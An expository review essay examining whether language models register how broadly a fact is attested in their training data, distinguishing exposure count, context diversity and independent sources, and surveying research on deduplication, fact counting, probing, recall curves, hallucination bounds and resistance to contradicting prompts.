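# Whether language models can sense how broadly a fact is attested across their training data

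## Exposure count, context diversity and independent sources

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a vast collection of web pages, books and articles well. The finished model can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, although it holds no index of the documents it learned from. Anything it retains about a fact is stored in the parameters, including any information about whether many people stated the fact independently or many pages copied one person's sentence.

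Three invented facts show the difference. A parish newsletter mentions once that the lighthouse at Carrow Point has 212 steps, and no other training document gives the number. A news agency reports that the Velm bridge will close in March, and 1,000 sites reprint the story word for word. Finally, 1,000 documents (obituaries, lecture notes, a company history, articles in local papers) say that the chemist Ines Tolvay was born in Marrick, relying on 300 reporters who each established it separately.

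*Exposure count* is how many times a fact occurs in the text a model trains on, copies included. It is 1 for the lighthouse and 1,000 for both the bridge and the chemist. *Context diversity* is how many wordings, document types and topics the fact appears in, which is one for the bridge and many for the chemist. *Source independence* is whether the fact reached each document separately or was copied from one document to another. The bridge has a single source and the chemist has 300.

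The bridge and the chemist differ in both diversity and independence, so another example helps separate the two. If a factory's press office announces 400 new jobs and 1,000 websites each reword the announcement, the wording varies as much as it does for the chemist, but there is still only one source.

| Fact | Exposure count | Context diversity | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse steps | 1 | one context | 1 |
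| Bridge closure | 1,000 | one wording | 1 |
| Factory jobs | 1,000 | many wordings | 1 |
| Chemist's birthplace | 1,000 | many wordings, document types and topics | 300 |

Breadth of attestation combines context diversity and source independence, and is distinct from exposure count. Research on news, where copying is common, makes a similar distinction. One text-matching program linked 18.9% of a large sample of articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, distinguish the similarity of two texts, the dependence of one report on another, the independence of the sources, and corroboration, meaning whether the claim is true. Their software measures similarity and estimates dependence, but they do not claim to establish independence or truth. Most research on language models has a similar gap between what software can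 measure and what researchers want to know.

### What an ideal reasoner would do with copies

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to follow in odds. A claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If a report is ten times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, one report multiplies the odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. Three independent reports of this kind multiply the odds by 1,000, giving 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

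Three copies of one report leave the probability at about 9%, because the multiplier for each further report has to take the earlier reports as given:

$$\frac{P(r_1,r_2,r_3\mid \text{true})}{P(r_1,r_2,r_3\mid \text{false})}=\frac{P(r_1\mid \text{true})}{P(r_1\mid \text{false})}\times\frac{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{true})}{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{false})}\times\frac{P(r_3\mid r_1,r_2,\text{true})}{P(r_3\mid r_1,r_2,\text{false})}$$

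A site that reprints agency copy without checking would have run the story whether or not it was true, so both of the later fractions equal 1. The fractions for another 997 such reprints would also equal 1.

Independence comes in degrees, so a count of sources is a simplification. A reprint by an editor who made one phone call first multiplies the odds by somewhere between 1 and 10. Counting 300 reporters at a factor of 10 each would multiply the odds by 10 to the power of 300, which is too much confidence in a chemist's birthplace, because reporters consult the same registries and inherit the same errors. Metales and colleagues also point to collusion, where outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying one another and so look independent.

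This reasoner treats varied wording only as a clue to the number of sources. Someone who reads about the factory's 400 jobs in 1,000 different phrasings might reasonably suspect many sources, but should return to 9% after learning of the press release.

### What training counts

Pretraining, the long phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, starts from parameters set at random. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the negative logarithm (so that a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot), and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the cost. It repeats this across the whole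 collection. Up to details of how the program cuts long documents into pieces, the total cost, or loss, is a sum over documents:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{d=1}^{N}\ell_d(\theta),\qquad \ell_d(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(x_{d,t}\mid x_{d,1},\dots,x_{d,t-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{d,t}$ for token number $t$ of document $d$.

The bridge story enters the loss as one document's term multiplied by 1,000, while the chemist enters as 1,000 different terms. Each term, whether from a reprint or an original report, is the negative log-probability of some tokens given earlier tokens in the same document. The formula has no variable for where a document got its information, and no term compares documents. A reprint therefore adds a full term to the loss, even though it adds zero to the Bayesian's log-odds.

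The loss terms have the same form but need not have the same effect. Once a model predicts the agency story almost perfectly, another reprint adds almost no loss and barely changes the parameters. This happens because the string has become predictable, not because training discounts copies. An independent report that happened to use the same words would have just as little effect.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some evidence that the training loss does little by itself to remove consistent errors. The experiments trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct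 solution 59.0%, measured against every error the generator could have produced. When a single false rule generated the errors, correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8% across all model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers. One other false rule was an exception, with the largest of these models favoring the correct solutions by 55.6% to 44.4%. The corpora contain no sources, and arithmetic is very different from news. Still, a mistake that 1,000 pages copy from one origin is consistent in much the same way as the false rules were, so these results give no reason to expect the loss to remove it.

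Breadth might still affect what a model learns, as a side effect of prediction. A model can lower its loss on the bridge story by storing one string, so that it predicts "March" after the agency's exact wording. For the chemist, "Marrick" follows different words in an obituary, a lecture note and a list of the town's notable residents. A stored sentence would help predict it in only one of these, while a general link between the woman and the town would help in all three. A fact learned from varied contexts should therefore be easier to elicit with an unfamiliar question.

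The kind of document that states a fact may also help a model sense how broadly the fact is attested. A model predicts text better if it recognises whether it is processing a court report or a forum post, so it may come to associate a fact with the kind of text that stated it. The evidence for this is indirect. Krestnikov's review of earlier research cites findings that truthfulness in models follows "personas", meaning types of author, and that models favour formal, polished text when claims conflict.

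Both routes lead to context diversity but not to source independence, because 1,000 rewordings of a press release could produce nearly the same terms in the loss as 1,000 documents with separate origins. To produce clearly different terms, the separate documents would have to show signs of separate reporting, such as details that only one reporter found or small contradictions.

### Copies on the web and copies in training

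The number of copies on the web is also a poor guide to exposure count, because developers delete duplicates before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented model, reports that removing identical documents cut its corpus by 66%, to 12.7 billion documents. Removing near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate then reduced it to 9.7 billion. A more recent pipeline, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compares documents across the entire training mixture and accepts some false matches in order to run faster. After such deduplication, the 1,000 reprints of the bridge story may reach the model as one document or a handful, while the factory and the chemist each keep most of their 1,000 mentions.

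Deduplication therefore roughly does what the Bayesian does, as long as the copies look alike. Metales and colleagues used MinHash, a standard method that compares compact fingerprints of overlapping word sequences. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

Some developers restore information about repetition after removing duplicates. The *FineWeb2* (2025) pipeline keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates but records the cluster's size, which the developers then use to decide which documents to repeat in training. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a document's presence in several separately filtered datasets as a sign of quality. In both cases, people measure something like breadth while preparing the data, and the model then trains on what they selected. But they count how often documents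 recur, and a page that appears in several datasets may still rely on a single source for each of its facts.

### How researchers count facts

To relate a model's behaviour to a fact's exposure count, researchers need the training text, which most commercial developers don't publish. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open models and their corpora. Nobody can count every statement of a fact by hand in trillions of tokens, so researchers usually use the *co-occurrence count* instead, which is how often the fact's subject and object appear in the same stretch of text. For the chemist, that means counting passages that contain both "Ines Tolvay" and "Marrick".

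The stretch of text can be a single sentence, as in *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025), which searched English Wikipedia sentence by sentence. The search ignored capitalisation and accepted alternative names, such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". Searchable indexes allow longer stretches and far larger collections. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that returns the count of a string in about 20 milliseconds and can find documents that contain several given strings. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes, including three complete web crawls from early 2025. *The COUNT* (2026) provides precomputed counts of short token sequences for all of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

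An index of whole documents can overcount how often two names appear together in a model's input, because models train on sequences of fixed length and names at opposite ends of a long article may never share a sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, avoided this by searching the training batches, the groups of sequences that the open model OLMo processed at each step. They looked for about 10,000 names in roughly 2 trillion tokens, which took 900 processors about a day. Batch counts also show how often a pair had appeared together by any given point in training, which an index of the finished corpus cannot show. For the end of training, the two methods nearly agree, with batch counts about 6% lower (a slope of 0.94).

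Names can be counted fairly well, but facts are harder to count. A search for the exact strings "Tolvay" and "Marrick" misses "the Marrick-born chemist" and every sentence that calls Tolvay "she". It also includes too much, since "Tolvay was not born in Marrick" and "Tolvay once lectured in Marrick" both contain the pair. Christoph and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts sentences that never express the relation. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work that found co-occurrence quite accurate for factual relations, but they warn that it is less reliable for common-sense ones, because a model could also learn what a historian is from many passages that don't contain both "researching history" and "historian".

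The count also doesn't separate copies from independent reports, which is a more serious omission for measuring breadth of attestation. Every reprint that remains in the training data adds one to the count, and so does every rewording that keeps the names. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a fact is presented has little effect on what they measured, but they did not test this. Their search tool records where each name occurs, so others could check.

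Exposure count, context diversity and number of sources are also confounded, because in ordinary text, facts that appear more often tend to appear in more wordings and come from more people. If a model recalls Paris as the capital of France better than it recalls the capital of a small district, any of the three may explain the difference, and a correlation with co-occurrence can't be used to tell which. Separating them takes experiments that vary one quantity while holding another fixed, which are expensive for large models. Merullo and colleagues give the cost of retraining as their reason for making no causal claims.

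### Three levels of sensing

Whether a model can "sense" a fact's support has at least three meanings.

The weakest is a *trace*, meaning that the model's behaviour differs with the data. Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them on thousands of facts. Accuracy was 26–33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and 79–89% for facts with more. This gap is a clear trace of exposure count, but it doesn't require the model to contain anything like a record of the count, because facts that were easier to learn would produce the same gap.

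Support is *decodable* when an outside tool can read it from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a text, typically several thousand at each layer for each token. Unlike parameters, which are fixed after training, they change with every input. Merullo and colleagues come close to a direct example. They measured how well a simple linear calculation (a linear relational embedding) approximated the model's own step from a subject to its object. They then fitted a statistical model that used the quality of this approximation to estimate how often the object's name had occurred in training. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates of how often the subject and object occurred together, which served as a proxy for how often the fact itself appeared, were hardly better than always guessing the average.

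Support is *usable* when the model itself acts on it or reports it. A model would meet this standard for source independence if, when asked about the factory and the chemist, it said without any hint in the prompt that the jobs figure seemed to come from a single announcement, and expressed less confidence in that figure. A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer.

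The tool that usually tests for decodability is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained on activations. In the linear form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, it computes

$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a category or leaves it as a number. To probe for exposure count, a researcher could run a model on sentences about 5,000 facts with known counts, record $h$ each time, fit $W$ and $b$ on 4,000 of them and see how well the probe estimates the counts of the rest.

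A good score on the held-out facts can still mislead. A flexible enough probe may score well because of its own capacity to fit patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy, called selectivity. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the target. In their example, a probe may predict part of speech from word frequency. Similarly, a probe that separated facts with 300 sources from facts with one could be detecting fame or exposure count, unless the researcher had matched the facts on both. A poor score is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form the probe is too simple to extract.

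Even a sound probe shows only that the information is there. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes a state that carries information from information the system could exploit, and takes successful decoding as a simple test of both. That is plausible if "exploit" means that a later layer could in principle do what the probe does. Whether any later layer does so is another matter, and it takes an intervention to find out. One method deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

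$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

and then lets the model carry on from $\tilde{h}$. If its answers change, and the deletion removed nothing else of importance, the model was using the information. Unchanged answers prove little, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the activations. A complementary method copies the component along $w$ from one input to another. With a probe for breadth, that would mean giving the lighthouse the chemist's value and checking whether the model became more confident about the 212 steps.

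In a small experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features most aligned with a probe to those that most affect a model's answers. The probe reads truth and falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They used an auxiliary network to split those activations into thousands of component features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features from this overlap flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. The experiment covered one probe in one model, tested on statements the model had been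 told to answer wrongly. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers, but most of the features closest to it were not among those that affected the answers most.

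## How the number of exposures shows in recall and confidence

Exposure count shows more clearly in models' behaviour than the other two quantities do. Researchers had established the basic pattern by 2023, and *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the early results. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents contained the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities. Both results concern entities rather than individual facts, and a famous person can still have an obscure birthplace. Newer studies of open models count something closer to the fact itself.

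### How steeply recall rises

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. The researchers asked the model about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the object of each fact. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of a correct answer at r = 0.93, with all languages pooled. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 after 125 billion.

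Recall of individual facts is less predictable than the figure of 0.93 suggests. The model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall presumably comes from grouping facts with similar counts, which hides most of the variation between them. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall fact by fact, based on whether each fact's count reached a cut-off, using the cut-off that worked best in each language. In English this was 108 documents, and it sorted 82% of the facts correctly. But the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. In Arabic the best cut-off was 3,485 documents. It sorted 83% of the facts correctly, and practically all the errors were facts that the model recalled despite a lower count. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases in languages other than English to transfer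 from English, where the same fact may be common. A count in one language can therefore understate a model's exposure to a fact.

The gap between rare and frequent facts remains when mentions are counted more accurately. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated English Wikipedia so that "the team" counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills when it refers to them, but "Buffalo" does not when it means the city. In their comparison, the precision of ordinary string searches fell as low as 27%, while the precision of searches using their annotations stayed above 97%. They then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on the annotated text. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about 11,000 entities, the models answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained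 on far more text, scored 8.7% and 67%.

Christoph and colleagues, whose eight small models also learned from Wikipedia, fitted a curve to their results:

$$F(x)=1-\left(L_0+\frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of sentences that contain both subject and object, and $F(x)$ is the probability that the model picks the right answer from a list. $L_0$ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, which they estimated at zero. They estimated $x_0$ at 0.88 for all models, while $\alpha$, which measures how much a model gains from further exposure, ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the model with the highest value, the formula gives these probabilities:

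| Matching sentences | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

The first matching sentence adds 7 percentage points, and the 9,000 sentences between the last two rows add 9. The curve seems too low for the most frequent facts, since the same model chose correctly for 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches. Larger models did better than smaller ones on rare facts, but about the same on frequent facts.

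Smith and colleagues put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used software to check almost 9,000 replies against bibliographic databases, with partial credit for a correct author, year or title. For 16 models of known size, the average quality of the references followed

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma\right)$$

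where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) The two variables explained 60% of the variation across four families of models, and 74% to 94% within single families. In the middle of the range, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 8 points higher out of 100. Ten times as many parameters added about 22 points in the Llama family.

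Smith and colleagues suggest that models store more facts than they have separate directions in their activations, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another, which researchers call superposition. Frequent exposure strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference, which would explain why a small model loses rare facts first. They offer this as motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and note that other accounts might also fit the data.

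The effect of frequency is less clear in two studies that give the model a text to read. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that the open model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in its training corpus as on questions whose answers were rare. When the model also received supporting text, accuracy still rose with frequency, but more slowly. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on questions about 100 documents, and on versions of the same documents with fictitious names. If exposure to the real names had helped, documents with frequent names should have lost the most accuracy when the names were replaced. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03, so there was no clear relationship. An average over all the names in a document is a crude measure, and the result has little bearing on the recall of single facts, though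 it does suggest that name counts are a poor substitute for fact counts.

### Why the curves do not prove cause

These studies all take the corpus as it is instead of varying only how often a fact appears, so part of the slope in their curves may come from how broadly facts are attested. Frequent facts also tend to have common words as answers and to belong to easier categories, such as capitals of large countries.

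In OLMo-7B, the link between frequency and recall was weak early in training and strengthened as the model processed more text. This timing makes it more plausible that more exposures improve recall, but the model would also learn easy facts sooner than hard ones if frequency had no effect.

Repeating the whole corpus comes closer to an experiment. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of each model on one, two, four and six passes through Wikipedia, with each additional pass repeating every document exactly. Smith and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues that relates how well models memorise facts to the number of passes. However, extra passes also lengthen training and raise the count of every fact at once, so they can't show what happens when one fact becomes more frequent than others. Testing that requires inventing facts, inserting some of them once and others 100 times, and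 training on the result. Gottesman and colleagues note that many studies of how models acquire knowledge have turned to synthetic data because researchers couldn't locate real facts in training data precisely enough.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a lower limit on errors from the number of facts that occur once in training. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

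The theorem behind this example makes strong assumptions. The training data contain no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Every question has a single correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern can help the model (one person's birthday tells it nothing about another's). The questions that test the model come from the same distribution as the training examples. For $N$ training examples, of which $|S|$ concern a question that occurs just once with an answer, the *singleton rate* is $sr=|S|/N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

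$$\text{err}\ \geq\ sr-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. To calculate it, one takes all the answers that the model rates above a threshold of $1/|E|$ and compares the total probability the model gives them with their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss, so pretraining should keep it small.

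The singleton rate comes from Good–Turing estimation, a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she caught only once. To estimate the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species, she can set aside each of the 1,000 in turn and check whether its species occurs among the other 999. For 200 it doesn't, so the estimate is 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday it states only once, about 20% of further questions from the same distribution will be about people whose birthday it never states.

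The correction terms matter unless the corpus is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million birthday statements, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%, minus $\delta$. With 100 million statements, the bound rises to about 18%, minus $\delta$.

It would be easy to conclude that models get wrong the facts they met once. The theorem doesn't imply this. The butterfly argument locates the unavoidable errors among people the model never met, and the number of singletons only serves to estimate how many such people there are. The second half of the theorem confirms this reading. It shows that some well-calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about

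$$sr-\frac{sr}{|E|+1}$$

which for birthdays is 364/365 of the singleton rate. This is the error rate of a model that remembers every birthday it has seen, including those it saw once, and picks one of 365 dates at random for everyone else. The theorem is therefore compatible with perfect recall of the 212 steps in the lighthouse at Carrow Point. Christoph and colleagues' curve is better evidence on that point, and it puts the probability of a correct choice at 19% after one matching sentence, compared with 12% after none.

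Copies undermine the estimate because Good–Turing estimation assumes that each observation is an independent draw. If a second website reprints each of the 200,000 once-mentioned birthdays in a corpus of a million statements, the singleton rate drops from 20% to zero and the guarantee disappears. Yet the corpus still covers the same people, and a model trained on it would have no more information about anyone else. Applying the bound to real training data would therefore require removing copies first, including reworded ones. The theorem also doesn't address whether a second exposure helps a model less when it comes from the same origin as the first. And since it assumes error-free data, it doesn't cover a false date that 1,000 pages copied from one another.

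### Token probability and agreement between samples

A model's uncertainty about an answer can provide information beyond whether the answer is right. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the average negative log probability per token instead, where a low value means high confidence.

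Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared this measure on common and uncommon questions. They asked two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series to name the parents of celebrities, then reversed the 1,513 pairs and asked for a child of each parent. ChatGPT's accuracy dropped from 58% to 13%. The share of its answers classed as uncertain, because their token probabilities did not meet a threshold, rose from 39% to 93%.

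These percentages exaggerate how well probability tracks exposure. Ni and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions, picking the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. When only 13% of the answers in a set are right, a threshold chosen this way will label most of them uncertain almost regardless of the model. They also assumed that the reversed questions were less familiar, without counting anything in the training data. Finally, a parent may have several children, and a model that divides its probability among several correct names looks unsure of each.

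Agreement between repeated samples is a related sign. If a model gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$, two independent samples match with probability

$$\sum_a p(a)^2$$

Two sampled answers will match at least 81% of the time if a model gives one date 90% of the probability, but only 0.3% of the time if it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Sampling is therefore a less direct way to measure the model's probabilities, but it works when a company does not disclose token probabilities, and a researcher can treat "3 July" and "July 3rd" as one answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. They observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The DeepSeek-V3 result is only an anecdote about one person's birthday in one model,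 and they did not measure how agreement changes with exposure count.

Agreement between repeated answers can also be high when the answers are wrong. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 always gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how the model splits words into tokens, a cause unrelated to exposure.

High probability has several causes besides frequent exposure, one of which is that some answers are easy to guess. A model whose training data never mentions a particular Brazilian footballer can still assign most of its probability to Portuguese as his native language. Such guesses, along with sentences that the search missed, probably contribute to the 12% that Christoph and colleagues' curve gives at zero matching sentences. The curve comes from a multiple-choice test, which makes guessing even easier.

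A model gives other answers a high probability because the words are common. When asked where an unfamiliar British chemist was born, it may give "London" a high probability because many people in its training data were born there. If the chemist was born in London, the model will seem to know the fact. To check, researchers can ask the same question about an invented person and measure the probability of "London". Only the extra probability for the real chemist could be evidence that the fact was in the training data.

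A further difficulty is that an answer's probability depends on how often it appears relative to competing answers. If a perfect predictor has read three times that Tolvay was born in Marrick, and has never read of another birthplace, it should give Marrick about as much probability as if it had read this 3,000 times. If it had read 3,000 mentions of Marrick and 3,000 of another town, the probability would fall to 50%. A higher count raises the probability only while the model is still learning the fact or when it shifts the balance against competing answers. After that, probability is nearly at its ceiling and can no longer be used to distinguish hundreds of exposures from thousands. Merullo and colleagues found log probabilities a poor basis for estimating counts.

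Training after pretraining can distort the probabilities too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Such training can also distort the confidence that a model states in words. Ni and colleagues found that this stated confidence was only weakly related to token probability for individual answers.

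### Resistance to contradiction

Researchers have tested how easily a model's answer changes by putting a false statement in the prompt before the question. If frequent exposure makes a fact harder to override, the model's resistance to the false statement could reveal differences in exposure that no longer show in the probability of its answer. Similarly, two people may both be sure that a shop closes at six, but a notice on the door saying "five" would more easily change the mind of someone who read the closing time once than of someone who has shopped there for years.

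Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a model's answer to a question depends on text placed in front of it. They called this susceptibility:

$$\chi=H(A\mid q)-H(A\mid C,q)$$

$A$ is the answer, $C$ is the added text, $q$ is the question, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the answer probabilities are. The difference is how much knowing which text was added reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if the added text never affects the answer. Du and colleagues used 122 kinds of question, such as official languages and capitals, each with 50 real and 50 invented entities, and placed 600 short statements before the questions.

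In Pythia-6.9B, susceptibility fell as the subject and answer appeared together more often in the Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus. The rank correlation of −0.23 was statistically significant but weak, since frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The clearest drop was in the upper limit, since rare facts ranged from hardly susceptible to very susceptible, while frequent ones were seldom very susceptible. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for only 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. The model was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, so if the counts came from the original corpus, some of them include copies that were not in its training data.

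Gottesman and colleagues, whose counts were more careful, also found that their models were harder to correct with a statement in the prompt when the fact's subject and object had appeared together more often in training.

The largest of these tests shows that the pattern is far from universal. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used 31 models to repeat a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. Each prompt assigned a country the capital of another, for example by stating that Poland's capital was London, and then asked for the country's capital. The 47,299 prompts covered 218 countries. The researchers ranked the countries by how common each name is in general text and recorded how often the model gave the true capital despite the false statement. In 17 of the 31 models, resistance to the false statement rose with frequency by the researchers' standard, which required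 a rank correlation of at least 0.3 and a gap of at least 5 percentage points between the most and least common tenths of countries. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | True capital, rarest tenth of countries | True capital, most common tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
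| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that Qwen3 trained on so much text, a reported 36 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia, that it may have learned even the most rarely mentioned country well enough that frequency no longer matters. The second is that a name's frequency in general text may not match its frequency in Qwen3's unpublished training data. Neither easily explains the smaller Qwen3 models, which reportedly trained on the same amount of text but show a strong frequency effect. Perhaps a model needs both a great deal of text and enough parameters before it recalls rare capitals as reliably as common ones.

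Frequency may have made little difference for Qwen3-14B simply because the model almost always repeated the false capital. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of the model, before post-training, gave the true capital about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

Resistance also depends heavily on the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course", Qwen3-14B went from almost never preferring the true capital to preferring it 95% of the time. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a passage of unrelated biology text between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. Neither change altered the model's stored knowledge. Exposure count may influence resistance, but a measurement with one prompt is at least as likely to reflect the prompt. Low resistance can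 also mean that the model had not learned the fact. The smaller Pythia models could not name who wrote the test books even without a contradiction.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models would still accept true statements after reading a list of 100 statements that were neither true nor false of the real world. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as the location of SpongeBob's home town, Bikini Bottom. Others used invented names that should appear nowhere in the training data. When the true statements were about the locations of cities, reading invented statements led the typical model to stop accepting about half of those it had accepted before. Reading fictional statements led it to stop accepting 17% to 27%.

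Dies and colleagues had no access to the training data and used proxies for exposure. They assumed that fiction with a wide audience was familiar, and checked this against the models' token probabilities, which have the weaknesses already described. A bigger limitation here is that they varied the familiarity of the statements used to disturb a belief, while the shop example concerns the familiarity of the belief being disturbed. Their evidence on the latter is only suggestive. When they grouped the withdrawn beliefs by theme, rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models.

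### Many copies or many sources

Recall, token probability, agreement and resistance could all be the same for the Velm bridge and for Ines Tolvay. A model that has learned both facts well will give "March" and "Marrick" high probability and repeat them across samples. Neither the probability nor the agreement between samples shows that one fact came from a single news agency and the other from 300 reporters.

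None of the studies counts sources, so they cannot settle whether the two facts would differ in practice. Differences in wording among the mentions also affect how to read the curves. Wikipedia contains few verbatim reprints, so most of the sentences that Christoph and colleagues matched probably differed in wording. Their curve may therefore show the effect of 1,000 varied mentions and overstate the effect of 1,000 copies. Gottesman and colleagues found that their models learned facts better from passages that named the entities than from passages that used pronouns or descriptions, which is some evidence that mentions are not interchangeable. But this effect depends on wording, so a press release that names everyone in full would benefit as much as an independent report.

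The count that Smith and colleagues used comes closest to a count of sources, because each work in OpenAlex is a separate publication. But it covers whole topics rather than single facts, and a topic with more publications also has more facts to know. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the number of facts in a topic with how much each one is reinforced. Separate publications are also not independent if they take a claim from the same earlier paper.

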